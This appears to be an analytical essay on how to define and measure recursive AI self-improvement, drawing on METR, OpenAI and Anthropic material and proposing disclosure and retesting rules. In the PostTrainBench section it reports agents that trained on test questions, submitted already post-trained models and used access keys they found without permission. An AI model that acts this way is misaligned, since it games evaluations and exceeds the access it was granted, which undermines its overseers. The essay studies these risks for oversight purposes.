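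*TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper on the design of such agents, reports newer scores for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score from 4.5 to 36.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 30.8 percent. The official version scored 44.8 percent, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79 percent of the gap between the pretrained and official versions. Opus 4.6 closed 36 percent of the gap in the earlier test, but that figure is an average over four models, so the comparison is rough.

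In one run that Rank and colleagues describe in detail, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. It searched for a public set of programming examples, wrote a training script, and added a filter to remove examples that overlapped with the test. Its first attempt, on 203,178 examples, ran out of time. It tried again with 20,000 examples and finally with 30,000, which raised the score from zero to 37.3 percent. The run cost $4.62 in Claude usage fees. It was the reverse of the run from A to B, because an AI did the research and engineering and none of the training data came from the model being trained.

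PostTrainBench scores an agent the same way whether it downloads its training data, writes the data itself, or has the small model it is training generate and check its own answers. Only the last is self-training. If a strong agent writes examples for a weak model, the weak model is learning from a better teacher, so the result isn't evidence that the agent could improve itself the same way.

Some agents also broke the rules by training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had already post-trained. A language model checks for both violations, and an offending run gets the untrained model's score. Other agents found access keys for AI services and used them without permission to generate synthetic data. This can produce a good model, but part of the improvement comes from the AI that wrote the data.

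The benchmark also doesn't measure gains in other skills. If B is much better than A at mathematics but no better at managing a training run, B may score no higher as an agent. Training on self-generated data would raise the score if it taught the research skill itself. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to teach this skill by training a model on records of agents carrying out many post-training tasks, so that the skill becomes part of the model's weights. A model that learned from records of its own successful attempts would be self-training and would also become a better AI researcher. The paper also describes ANDES, a system that gives an agent a procedure for generating training data and uses reports on the trained model's weaknesses to decide what to generate next.

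Tests like these may not stay useful for long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### What OpenAI's usage records count

A company can also track its own use of agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices.

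These figures measure how long agents run and what they cost, which can differ greatly from what they achieve. An agent that spends eight hours on something a person could finish in one still adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI also found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which is far from fully automated research. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown.

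The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced at the same time can handle tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That sounds close to the High level for AI Self-improvement, but OpenAI doesn't assign a level based on the research figures. Its post mentions the *Preparedness Framework* only in connection with Astra's cyberattack abilities.

To show what the agents were doing, OpenAI sorted their output using a classification of AI research work from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. It has six phases:

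1. Decide what to work on and where to put resources.
2. Design ideas and specifications.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training, tests and hardware.
5. Analyse experiments, models and outside work.
6. Communicate findings and decisions.

Agent output increased in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring of training runs then grew notably, while high-level planning remained a tiny share of the output.

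The third phase matters most for self-generated data because it includes datasets alongside code. If building a dataset is AI research work, a model that replaces people who wrote training examples has automated some AI research. That supports counting A's 600,000 solutions. But "build" in Epoch AI's phrase could mean writing the examples or organising their production, so it is unclear whether the people A replaced were researchers or only mathematics tutors.

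OpenAI's method would probably miss A's solutions because it counts the output of coding agents. Suppose an agent writes a 2,000-token script that makes A attempt a million problems, at 2,000 tokens each. The records would include the script but not A's attempts, which total 2 billion tokens, because A is answering problems inside a training pipeline rather than acting as a coding agent. If OpenAI did include them, the attempts would count as much as a million such scripts. A token count can therefore make self-generated data look like almost none of the work or nearly all of it, depending on which outputs the company includes.

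A better measure would take into account how much the work matters. In a July analysis of reports that Anthropic was merging eight times as much code a day, METR (2026) used a standard formula from economics:

speed-up = M^β

In this formula, M^β, M is the factor by which output increases on one kind of work, and β is the share of time researchers spent on that work before AI. If coding took half their time, producing eight times as much code makes them 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. This assumes the new code is as good as the old.

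The same formula applies to A's solutions. Suppose that writing worked solutions took 2 percent of a research group's time, and A increases the number of solutions a thousandfold. The speed-up is 1,000^0.02, or about 1.15, which is small because people had spent so little of their time writing solutions. This figure omits the main benefit, that B is a better model than A, because formulas for researchers' productivity don't count improvements made directly to the model.

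Even a large and careful staff survey would also miss a self-play run that improved a model overnight, since the run wouldn't make any member of staff faster at their own job. Surveys can have other problems too. METR (2026), which surveyed people in the spring about the value they got from AI tools, considers surveys useful but flawed, because respondents struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately. In a separate review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions.

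### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team was not unanimous and that a factor closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team.

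The main public evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4.

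Gains from self-generated data would appear in such an index, because it measures results regardless of their cause. The index may even exaggerate these gains, because benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, where a developer can automatically check a model's attempts and train on the good ones. If self-training caused much of the rise, progress on work that is hard to check could be much slower. METR itself considers the link between these scores and wider ability uncertain.

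METR's estimate of the cause is more tentative. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October. If the pace has doubled, an 80 percent share means Anthropic would still have been moving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

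When METR refers to AI's help, it mostly means AI assisting human researchers. One researcher it interviewed recalled that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and said they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although staff described early signs of such contributions.

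The public figures don't divide the 80 percent by type of contribution. Bot Mutiny points out that METR gives no separate figures for the stages of training, so a reader can't tell how much came from AI-written code and how much, if any, from AI-written training data, graders or training environments. METR may have seen enough to make a rough division. It lists measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning among the data it received, along with the training compute used in each domain, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which an outsider would need to begin separating the causes.

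Anthropic's position changed quickly. In August, it reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was a speedup of just under two times, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Later that month, it determined on the basis of expected progress that it had met the threshold.

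Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. The argument is reasonable if METR's central estimates are right, since about double the pace and an AI share of about 80 percent would meet both main conditions. It is weaker on attribution because Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80 percent estimate.

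Cotra also estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become. Part of normal progress comes from growth in computing power, so if that growth continues at its usual rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or roughly four to nine times. After allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten times.

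The calculation assumes that all the extra progress in methods came from faster researchers. In Anthropic's example, doubling the overall rate requires three years' worth of normal progress in methods in one year, which implies a ninefold speed-up in labour (3²). But if a new form of self-play supplied one of those three years, researchers would need only a fourfold speed-up (2²) to supply the other two. The same overall pace could therefore reflect very different amounts of automated research. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times, which fits Cotra's estimate well. However, they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

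### Whether the speed-up came from reinforcement learning

One rival explanation of the doubling involves self-generated data. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a discussion thread still active in November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the best models' scores across the field had already begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's models accounted for almost all of that speedup. Anthropic's models showed no similar speedup until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled.

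Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration that year. The likely cause was large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, the method behind o1. So nostalgebraist asks why the same method shouldn't also explain Anthropic's acceleration, which came a year or so later.

Epoch AI's findings support the first half of this argument. It found that progress on several measures of ability clearly accelerated, which seemed to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. One would expect this pattern if training on checked attempts caused the acceleration.

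If nostalgebraist is right, self-generated data produced much of the doubling at Anthropic, and people did most of the research. The observed doubling would then fail the attribution condition, read literally. If METR is right, agents did enough of the researchers' work to account for most of the current pace.

Like Anthropic, METR thinks that causes other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025, when Anthropic's trend changed. They differ over why the faster pace has lasted. METR credits AI because of internal evidence it saw, and that deserves some weight, but Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. We can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right, because under either one the scores would rise faster from late 2025 onward.

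Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, proposes a different correction. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but researchers also use computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive and the company also gives them four times the computing power for experiments, software progress becomes four times as fast. The extra labour alone would make it only about 2.1 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company with such productive researchers would have a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, and that including this extra computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

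If the company bought the computing power only because agents had made more experiments worth running, one could credit the whole increase to AI. Anthropic lists growth in computing power among the causes that don't count, which suggests it would credit AI with less, but it doesn't discuss computing power that a company bought because of automation.

### When two causes arrive together

Self-generated data raises the same difficulty, because a company is likely to improve its self-training and its coding agents in the same year. Suppose a developer could repeat one year four times, with neither improvement, with each one alone, and with both, and measure progress in points on a scale with no upper limit.

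| | People write the code | Agents write most of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Old self-training method | 10 points | 14 points |
| Better self-training method | 16 points | 26 points |

Agents that write code and a better method together add 16 points to the original 10. The agents add 4 points under the old method but 10 under the better one, because they can quickly build the checkers and practice tasks that the better method needs. Their share of the 16-point gain is 25 percent if we count only the 4 points they add on their own, and 62.5 percent if we count all 10 points that would be lost without them. The average is about 44 percent. Even with exact measurements, the share depends on how we choose to divide the joint effect.

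In practice, the developer sees only the 10 points of a normal year and the 26 points of the new one. It can recover part of the table by experiment. For example, it can estimate the effect of self-generated data by training two otherwise identical small models, one with the data and one without, and comparing them. Such comparisons are routine in machine learning, though effects on a small model may not carry over to a large one.

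Estimating the effect of AI-written code is harder because it would require researchers to work without AI. METR tried this with software developers, giving them tasks to do with and without AI tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that developers were increasingly declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably measure the time spent by developers who ran several agents at once.

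The contribution of self-generated data is therefore probably the easier of the two to measure, although the public figures don't cover it. If a developer published the results of such paired training runs, outsiders could put an upper limit on how much of its acceleration could have come from anything else. The developer would also have to record who built the checkers and practice tasks. In the example, better self-training adds 6 points on its own. None of those points count as automated research if people designed the method and built the tasks, but some do if agents built them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thinks METR's findings make it more urgent to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, and the example shows why better data alone wouldn't settle that question.

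### Objections to OpenAI's fivefold indicator

The critics who complained that OpenAI never defines a "generational improvement" also argue that the indicator for its Critical level, a fivefold speedup in progress, would be met too late. Six months at that pace would produce two and a half years of progress before the company had to stop, compared with one year at Anthropic's doubled rate.

METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that the measurement would be rough as well. METR's central figure was 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave results from about 40 percent lower to 50 percent higher. With proportionally similar errors, a company whose true pace was exactly fivefold could get an estimate from about 2.9 to 7.6, so it could cross the threshold and report in good faith that it hadn't.

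The critics' other main complaint is that OpenAI judges its own progress. Outside organisations had tested GPT-5.5's biological and cyber abilities, but none had tested its capacity for self-improvement. The critics propose that an independent body should make the decision, and that OpenAI should halt when a model succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person two months. A limit on task length has a clear advantage for self-generated data because nobody has to find out why the model improved. But METR would have to supply the measurement, and tasks that long are expensive to build and slow to score.

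OpenAI's September post partly answers these objections. The company accepts that its measurements are preliminary, and it wants the law to require it and other developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It also promises to slow or stop if it finds an unacceptable risk. Fortune described the figures as unusually detailed, but OpenAI produced them itself, and it also decides which risks are unacceptable.

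There is also a case for setting the threshold high, because a company can reasonably demand stronger evidence before it halts development, as OpenAI would have to, than before it monitors its models more closely, as Anthropic plans to. OpenAI's High level also provides an earlier warning, though a series of models that improve mainly through one another's data might never trigger it.

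## Five ways to define self-improvement, tested on the same cases

Whether a cause of progress should count as self-improvement is a question of definition that no measurement can settle. People in the field use at least five definitions. The widest covers almost every reasoning model now in use, while the narrowest may not cover anything that exists yet.

### How people in the field use the term

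Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told TIME that recursive self-improvement, in the broadest sense, is already "a present phenomenon" (quoted in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*). TIME also reported that Claude was writing 70 to 90 percent of the code used to develop Anthropic's future models, so even this broad sense seems to be about AI doing engineering work. Training on self-generated data was routine well before AI wrote that much code.

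A single article can contain two senses of the term. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to AI helping to speed up AI research, which Anthropic said it was already beginning to see. The article also reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. A month later, Anthropic used the term only for something close to what Clark had forecast.

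OpenAI's September post on research acceleration uses the abbreviation "RSI" without spelling it out, as the programmer Willison (2026) noticed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* says the company means AI that helps develop more capable AI, which can then contribute to further advances. On that reading, people could stay in charge throughout.

Others reserve the term for a loop that runs without people. One researcher told Der Spiegel (2026) that AI-written code is not yet genuine recursive self-improvement, because people still choose which code the AI should improve and have to check the result line by line. The computer scientist Mark Riedl, quoted in Scientific American, called companies' talk of recursive self-improvement a "hype train".

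The choice of definition can also change what a company's assurances mean. In Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls training an AI to make a better AI "really scary" and, according to Silver, says OpenAI isn't pursuing it. The forum post *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn’t plan to do recursive self improvement* treats this as a probable misunderstanding, since automating AI research seemed to be part of OpenAI's plan. A commenter suggests that Altman meant only a loop without human intervention and didn't object to one model helping to build the next.

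Turing Post, a newsletter, ranks claims of self-improvement by strength. The weakest claim is that AI contributes to its own development. A stronger one is that this contribution makes the next round of development more effective, and a still stronger one is that the process can continue without people directing it. Evidence for the weakest claim, such as the share of code that AI writes, is easy to mistake for evidence for the others.

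### Five definitions and the case for each

A safety threshold could define self-improvement in any of these ways:

1. Data: a model trains on material that it, or an earlier version of it, wrote.
2. Approval: an AI improves itself or builds its successor without human direction or approval.
3. Automation: AI does the work of AI researchers and engineers.
4. Pace: AI progress speeds up by a set amount, whatever the cause.
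5. Compounding: each round of improvement makes the next one bigger or quicker.

The data definition is the easiest to apply. A developer knows which model wrote which training text, and an inspector could confirm this from the company's records. Neither has to forecast anything or work out why a model improved. The definition also applies before any acceleration begins, while there is still plenty of time to act.

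The approval definition protects people's ability to stop self-improvement. If someone has to agree to each improvement, that person can refuse, and an AI with bad goals can't pass them to a successor without anyone seeing. This reasoning applies equally whether AI progress is fast or slow.

The case for the automation definition is that good researchers are scarce, but if AI can do their work, a company can add more by running more copies. A developer can also test for the relevant skills before those skills have had much effect.

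Clymer and colleagues suggest a concrete version, in which AI agents have automated most of a company's research and engineering once losing the agents would hurt its productivity more than laying off half its researchers and software engineers. If agents double what each person produces, the two losses are about equal, so the threshold is roughly a doubling of individual productivity. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but even half the median answer would be at the threshold. The company determined that it had met its own threshold eight months later.

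The pace definition follows most directly from the worry about speed. If a government has six months to prepare for a new weapon-relevant ability instead of the year it would once have had, it makes no difference whether agents or self-play shortened the time.

Clymer and colleagues' second threshold is close to this. A company reaches it when AI agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities rapidly, for example within a year. The improvement can come from better research or from a model learning from its own data, but it must take less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run and no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give.

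The compounding definition is the closest to I. J. Good's original idea. People can catch up after a single large jump ends, but they fall further behind each time if the gains keep growing. This definition also addresses what researchers dispute. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that interviewees accepted that AI can improve AI development but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound.

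### The Beijing red line

The best-known example of the approval definition is the red line that scientists agreed to propose at an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an AI must never be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so it clearly includes training a successor.

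Read literally, the red line limits what an AI is able to do, so a model that could retrain itself if given the chips would cross it even if nobody ever provided them. The statement also requires both approval and assistance, so an agent that had a manager's permission to train its successor but needed no help would cross the line. Field and colleagues quote a shorter version without "and assistance", which would allow the same agent.

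The statement doesn't specify how much a single approval can cover. In 2015, Altman suggested that regulators could require human intervention before self-improving software moved forward "on each iteration". If an iteration means one update to the weights, this is impractical for modern training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates in about 198 hours, so someone would have had to approve one every 69 seconds. If one approval covers the whole run, a company could approve a run of any length and power in advance.

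Chen and colleagues offer a useful middle course by distinguishing three degrees of human involvement. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal guides the improvement while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In the third, a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements with no human review. Nearly all the research they surveyed is in the second group, as are the run from A to B and most self-play. A red line against closed loops would allow that work and still be a meaningful limit.

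Requiring human approval would not guarantee that reviewers understood what they approved. A reviewer who must approve 200 of an agent's changes in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and a company in a race will be tempted to shorten the review. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their models are trained and tested, even after AI takes over the work. This suggests that a reasonable test of approval is whether the reviewer could explain what changed and why the result is still safe.

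IDAIS puts the burden on developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems won't cross a red line. For self-improvement, that would mean showing that a training loop isn't improving a model past a threshold, and Chen and colleagues found no method for this in the technical literature.

### Six cases

Four of the test cases are familiar: the run from A to B, ordinary reinforcement learning with automatic checks, AlphaZero, and a proposer-solver system such as R-Zero.

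The fifth is an agent that designs and runs its successor's post-training. Chen and colleagues describe a real system, A-Evolve-Training, that comes close. Over several weeks and four rounds, it ran the whole post-training process for a 30-billion-parameter model. It proposed changes to the data and the method, started the training runs, read the results and decided what to keep. No person was involved in these steps, though people had set the objective and the limits of the search. The model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000, and the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score kept reaching new highs while the external one didn't move, and it began treating a high internal score as a warning.

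In the sixth case, people invent a new self-training method, write all the code and start every run, and their company's overall rate of progress doubles for a year.

A threshold meant to warn of lost oversight or dangerous speed should apply to the fifth and sixth cases, at least at a frontier company, and not to the others. B is only better at math than A, AlphaZero can only play games, and R-Zero stopped improving after three rounds.

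| Case | Data | Approval | Automation | Pace | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run from A to B | Yes | No | No | No | No, there is only one round |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Yes | No, if one approval covers a run | No | Not now, but perhaps in 2024 | No sign of it so far |
| AlphaZero | Yes | No, if one approval covers a run | No | Only in board games | Not for long, because perfect play is a limit |
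| Proposer-solver system | Yes | No, if one approval covers a run | Partly, if it builds engineering tasks | No | No, the gains shrink |
| Agent that runs its successor's post-training | Only if a related model wrote the data | Yes, unless approving the project is enough | Yes | Only if it speeds up progress | Only if the successor does the job better |
| Human-run method that doubles progress | Yes | No | No | Yes | Only if the gains keep growing |

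### False alarms and misses

The data definition wrongly flags all four harmless cases. It can also miss the agent, which might train its successor entirely on text that people wrote. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar in PostTrainBench when it used a public set of examples to teach a small model to program. The definition is both too broad and too narrow because the origin of the data has little to do with who is doing the research or how fast it is progressing.

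The approval definition avoids those false alarms if one approval can cover a run, but then a manager's signature at the start of the project might also clear the agent. The definition misses the human-run method under any reading, because people approve everything.

The automation definition gives the right result for the first three cases and covers the agent. Its result for proposer-solver systems depends on whether they build engineering tasks, as Self-play SWE-RL does, or only write mathematics questions, as R-Zero does. It fails to cover the human-run method because no AI does a researcher's job there.

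This definition may also count research that makes no model more capable. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which its agents worked on a safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had recovered 23 percent of the performance lost by relying on the weak supervisor. The agents recovered 97 percent, in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000 in computing power. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people chose the problem and the scoring. Although a safety policy should encourage better supervision, it makes sense to count this work, because agents that can design and run these experiments can probably do the same for experiments on capabilities.

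The pace definition covers the human-run method but could miss the agent. A-Evolve-Training nearly matched the best human entry, and a company that replaced its post-training staff with such a system might lose much of its oversight without improving its models any faster. The definition also raises false alarms, because a company could double its rate of progress just by buying far more chips, with people in charge of everything. The first reasoning models might have met the definition in 2024, when several measures of ability began rising faster. It's debatable whether that would have been a false alarm, since new abilities were arriving sooner.

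The compounding definition handles the four harmless cases well, but it considers only whether gains grow from round to round and ignores their size. Suppose the first round adds 0.1 points to an ability score and each later gain is 5 percent larger than the one before. These gains compound, so they meet the definition, yet after 20 rounds they total only 3.3 points. A series that starts with a 40-point gain and halves it each round doesn't meet the definition, even though its total approaches 80 points. A developer would also need several rounds to tell the two patterns apart, and 60 of the 80 points would come in the first two.

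No single definition reliably covers both dangerous cases, but a threshold that applied when *either* automation or pace reached a set level would cover both. Anthropic's acceleration route requires both together, so it probably excludes the human-run method. An "either" rule would sometimes apply to a company that had only bought more chips. That would be a serious problem if the rule required a halt, but a small one if it required an extra round of testing.

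### What 25 AI researchers think of such lines

Field and colleagues' interviews with 25 people give some idea of how researchers view these choices. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Field and colleagues recruited seven of the participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate research, what companies would do with such systems, and which rules might help.

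The interviewers told interviewees that an "intelligence explosion" meant exponential growth in capabilities that eventually needs no human intervention, which combines the compounding and approval definitions. For automated research, they asked about systems able to "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". They chose this broad wording to avoid steering people towards one scenario, but A's 600,000 solutions could arguably satisfy it. So although 20 interviewees ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, their ranking doesn't show how much automation they had in mind.

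Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which coding assistants gradually become collaborators and then run whole research projects on their own. Of the 21 who clearly addressed whether current trends would continue until AI can match human AI researchers, Field counts 12 who expected them to. People at frontier companies mostly saw no fundamental obstacle, while academics more often thought a conceptual breakthrough was needed. Sixteen expressed some doubt about positive feedback, but only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

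A few answers directly concern self-generated data. One researcher at a frontier company thought an important threshold was whether a model can evaluate and rank its own answers, because human time would then stop limiting progress. That threshold is close to asking whether the model has a generation-verification gap. Another thought data might set the ceiling on self-improvement, and five interviewees in total raised data as a possible limit.

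The interviewees disagreed about red lines, and even supporters saw problems with them. The main one, which Field and colleagues call the specification problem, is that the more precisely a rule defines its threshold, the less the threshold resembles the risk it is supposed to address. For example, the data definition is very precise but mostly flags harmless training. Interviewees also doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and one argued that AI might reach a threshold set today without much happening.

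Five people clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. In his later article, Field writes that all the interviewees agreed on the need for more visibility into AI development. But a person can want both disclosure and thresholds, so only the five people's answers are evidence that researchers would accept disclosure in place of thresholds. All these counts are rough, because Field developed the categories alone and the team used Claude to sort some of the answers. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

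### Constant alarms, relabelling and late alarms

If nearly every model crosses a threshold, companies will probably soon reduce the safeguards it requires until they cost very little. A model that really was dangerous would then get the same weak safeguards.

Narrow definitions have the opposite weakness, because a company can change how it works, or how it describes its work, to stay outside them. To avoid the data definition, it could keep two unrelated families of models, have each write training data for the other, and truthfully report that no model trains on its own outputs. It could avoid the approval definition by having someone click an approval button between rounds. It could avoid the automation definition by labeling the remaining staff's work "research" and all of the agents' work "data preparation".

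Even an honest company may move its work to where a rule doesn't apply. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2 percent, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2 percent, making up for about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI was following its own rule, which covered only Astra. If a threshold restricted self-training but not a similar method, researchers would probably switch methods just as quickly.

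The definitions based on pace and compounding are harder to get around by relabelling because they depend on results, but results come late. Suppose each round of improvement takes half as long as the one before, starting at eight weeks, and the company reviews its progress every 13 weeks. At the first review it has completed only two rounds, too few for anyone to be sure of a trend. Three more rounds finish in the next two and a half weeks. No real company could keep halving its training time like this, but a quarterly review would be too slow even if the halving lasted only for those five rounds.

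Preparation takes even longer. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend need more than two years of work, so a company that began only after it measured a doubling would be far too late. Anthropic lets expected progress meet a threshold, which helps, but this replaces a measurement with a forecast by the company that would bear the costs.

### Disclosure and retesting

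A developer could instead keep the self-improvement threshold narrow and separately require that, whenever training produces a large gain, it retest the model for dangerous capabilities and disclose what role self-generated data played. Google's reassessment rule already requires some of this for models the company plans to release.

The main advantage is that a false alarm is much less of a burden. When AlphaZero mastered chess, the developer would have had to run tests, which would have shown that it still couldn't write code or design a weapon. Under a broad self-improvement threshold, the same result would have required the safeguards meant for a runaway system. With the human-run method, retesting would also show the company what matters most, which is what each new model could do, even though no AI had done any research.

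The duty to retest should apply to large gains of any kind. If it covered only gains from self-generated data, the developer would first have to work out where the gain came from, which is the problem the rule is meant to avoid. The developer should also measure gains against the last model it fully tested. Suppose a gain of five points requires a new test, and ten runs add four points each. If the developer compares each run only with the one before, it never has to retest, even though the model gains 40 points in total. If it compares each run with the last fully tested model, it has to retest after every second run.

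Self-generated data matters more for the disclosure. A useful report would include:

- which models wrote the training data, and how much of it
- what checked the data, and whether people or AI built the problems and the checkers
- how much worse a comparable model does without the data
- how the size of the gains and the length of each round have changed

This would help outsiders distinguish a human-run method from automated research, and notice if gains started to compound.

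Companies will reasonably object that such a report could help their competitors, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment. A company could give the full version to its government and publish a summary. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers quickly tell their home governments about catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, and suggest that governments continuously evaluate models used only inside companies. Field says the US government should run its own benchmark of the length of tasks AI can complete, and hold regular anonymous interviews with researchers at the leading companies. Transformer argues that policymakers should start by demanding more data on how much research AI already does.

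OpenAI supports a legal duty to publicly track progress toward recursive self-improvement (RSI). Such a law would need to specify what companies must measure, because "progress toward RSI" could mean the share of code that AI writes at one company and the ability to train a successor unaided at another. A list of facts about data, checkers and gains avoids most of that difficulty, because a company can report those facts without deciding whether they amount to self-improvement.

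Disclosure and retesting don't by themselves slow development. In the fast series from B to C, D and beyond, the company builds a new model every four weeks. If a full set of tests takes six weeks and one team tests the models one at a time, then after 24 weeks the company will have built six models and finished testing at most four. The backlog keeps growing, and each untested model is already generating training data for the next.

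One remedy is to forbid a developer from training a new model on data from an earlier one until the earlier model has had any safety test it is due. Each generation would then take ten weeks, four to train and six to test, so testing would limit how quickly developers could produce new generations. The ban should apply only between models separated by a large gain, because ordinary reinforcement learning generates fresh data after every update and would otherwise have to stop thousands of times. A company that accepted the delay alone could fall behind, which is an argument for making the ban law.

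The approach also depends on good tests. If the tests miss a new ability, the developer can retest after every gain and still approve a dangerous model. METR has found that the skills relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A company that chose its own tests could also pick ones that make its gains look small, so an outside body should choose at least some of them and change them often enough that a developer can't train for them.
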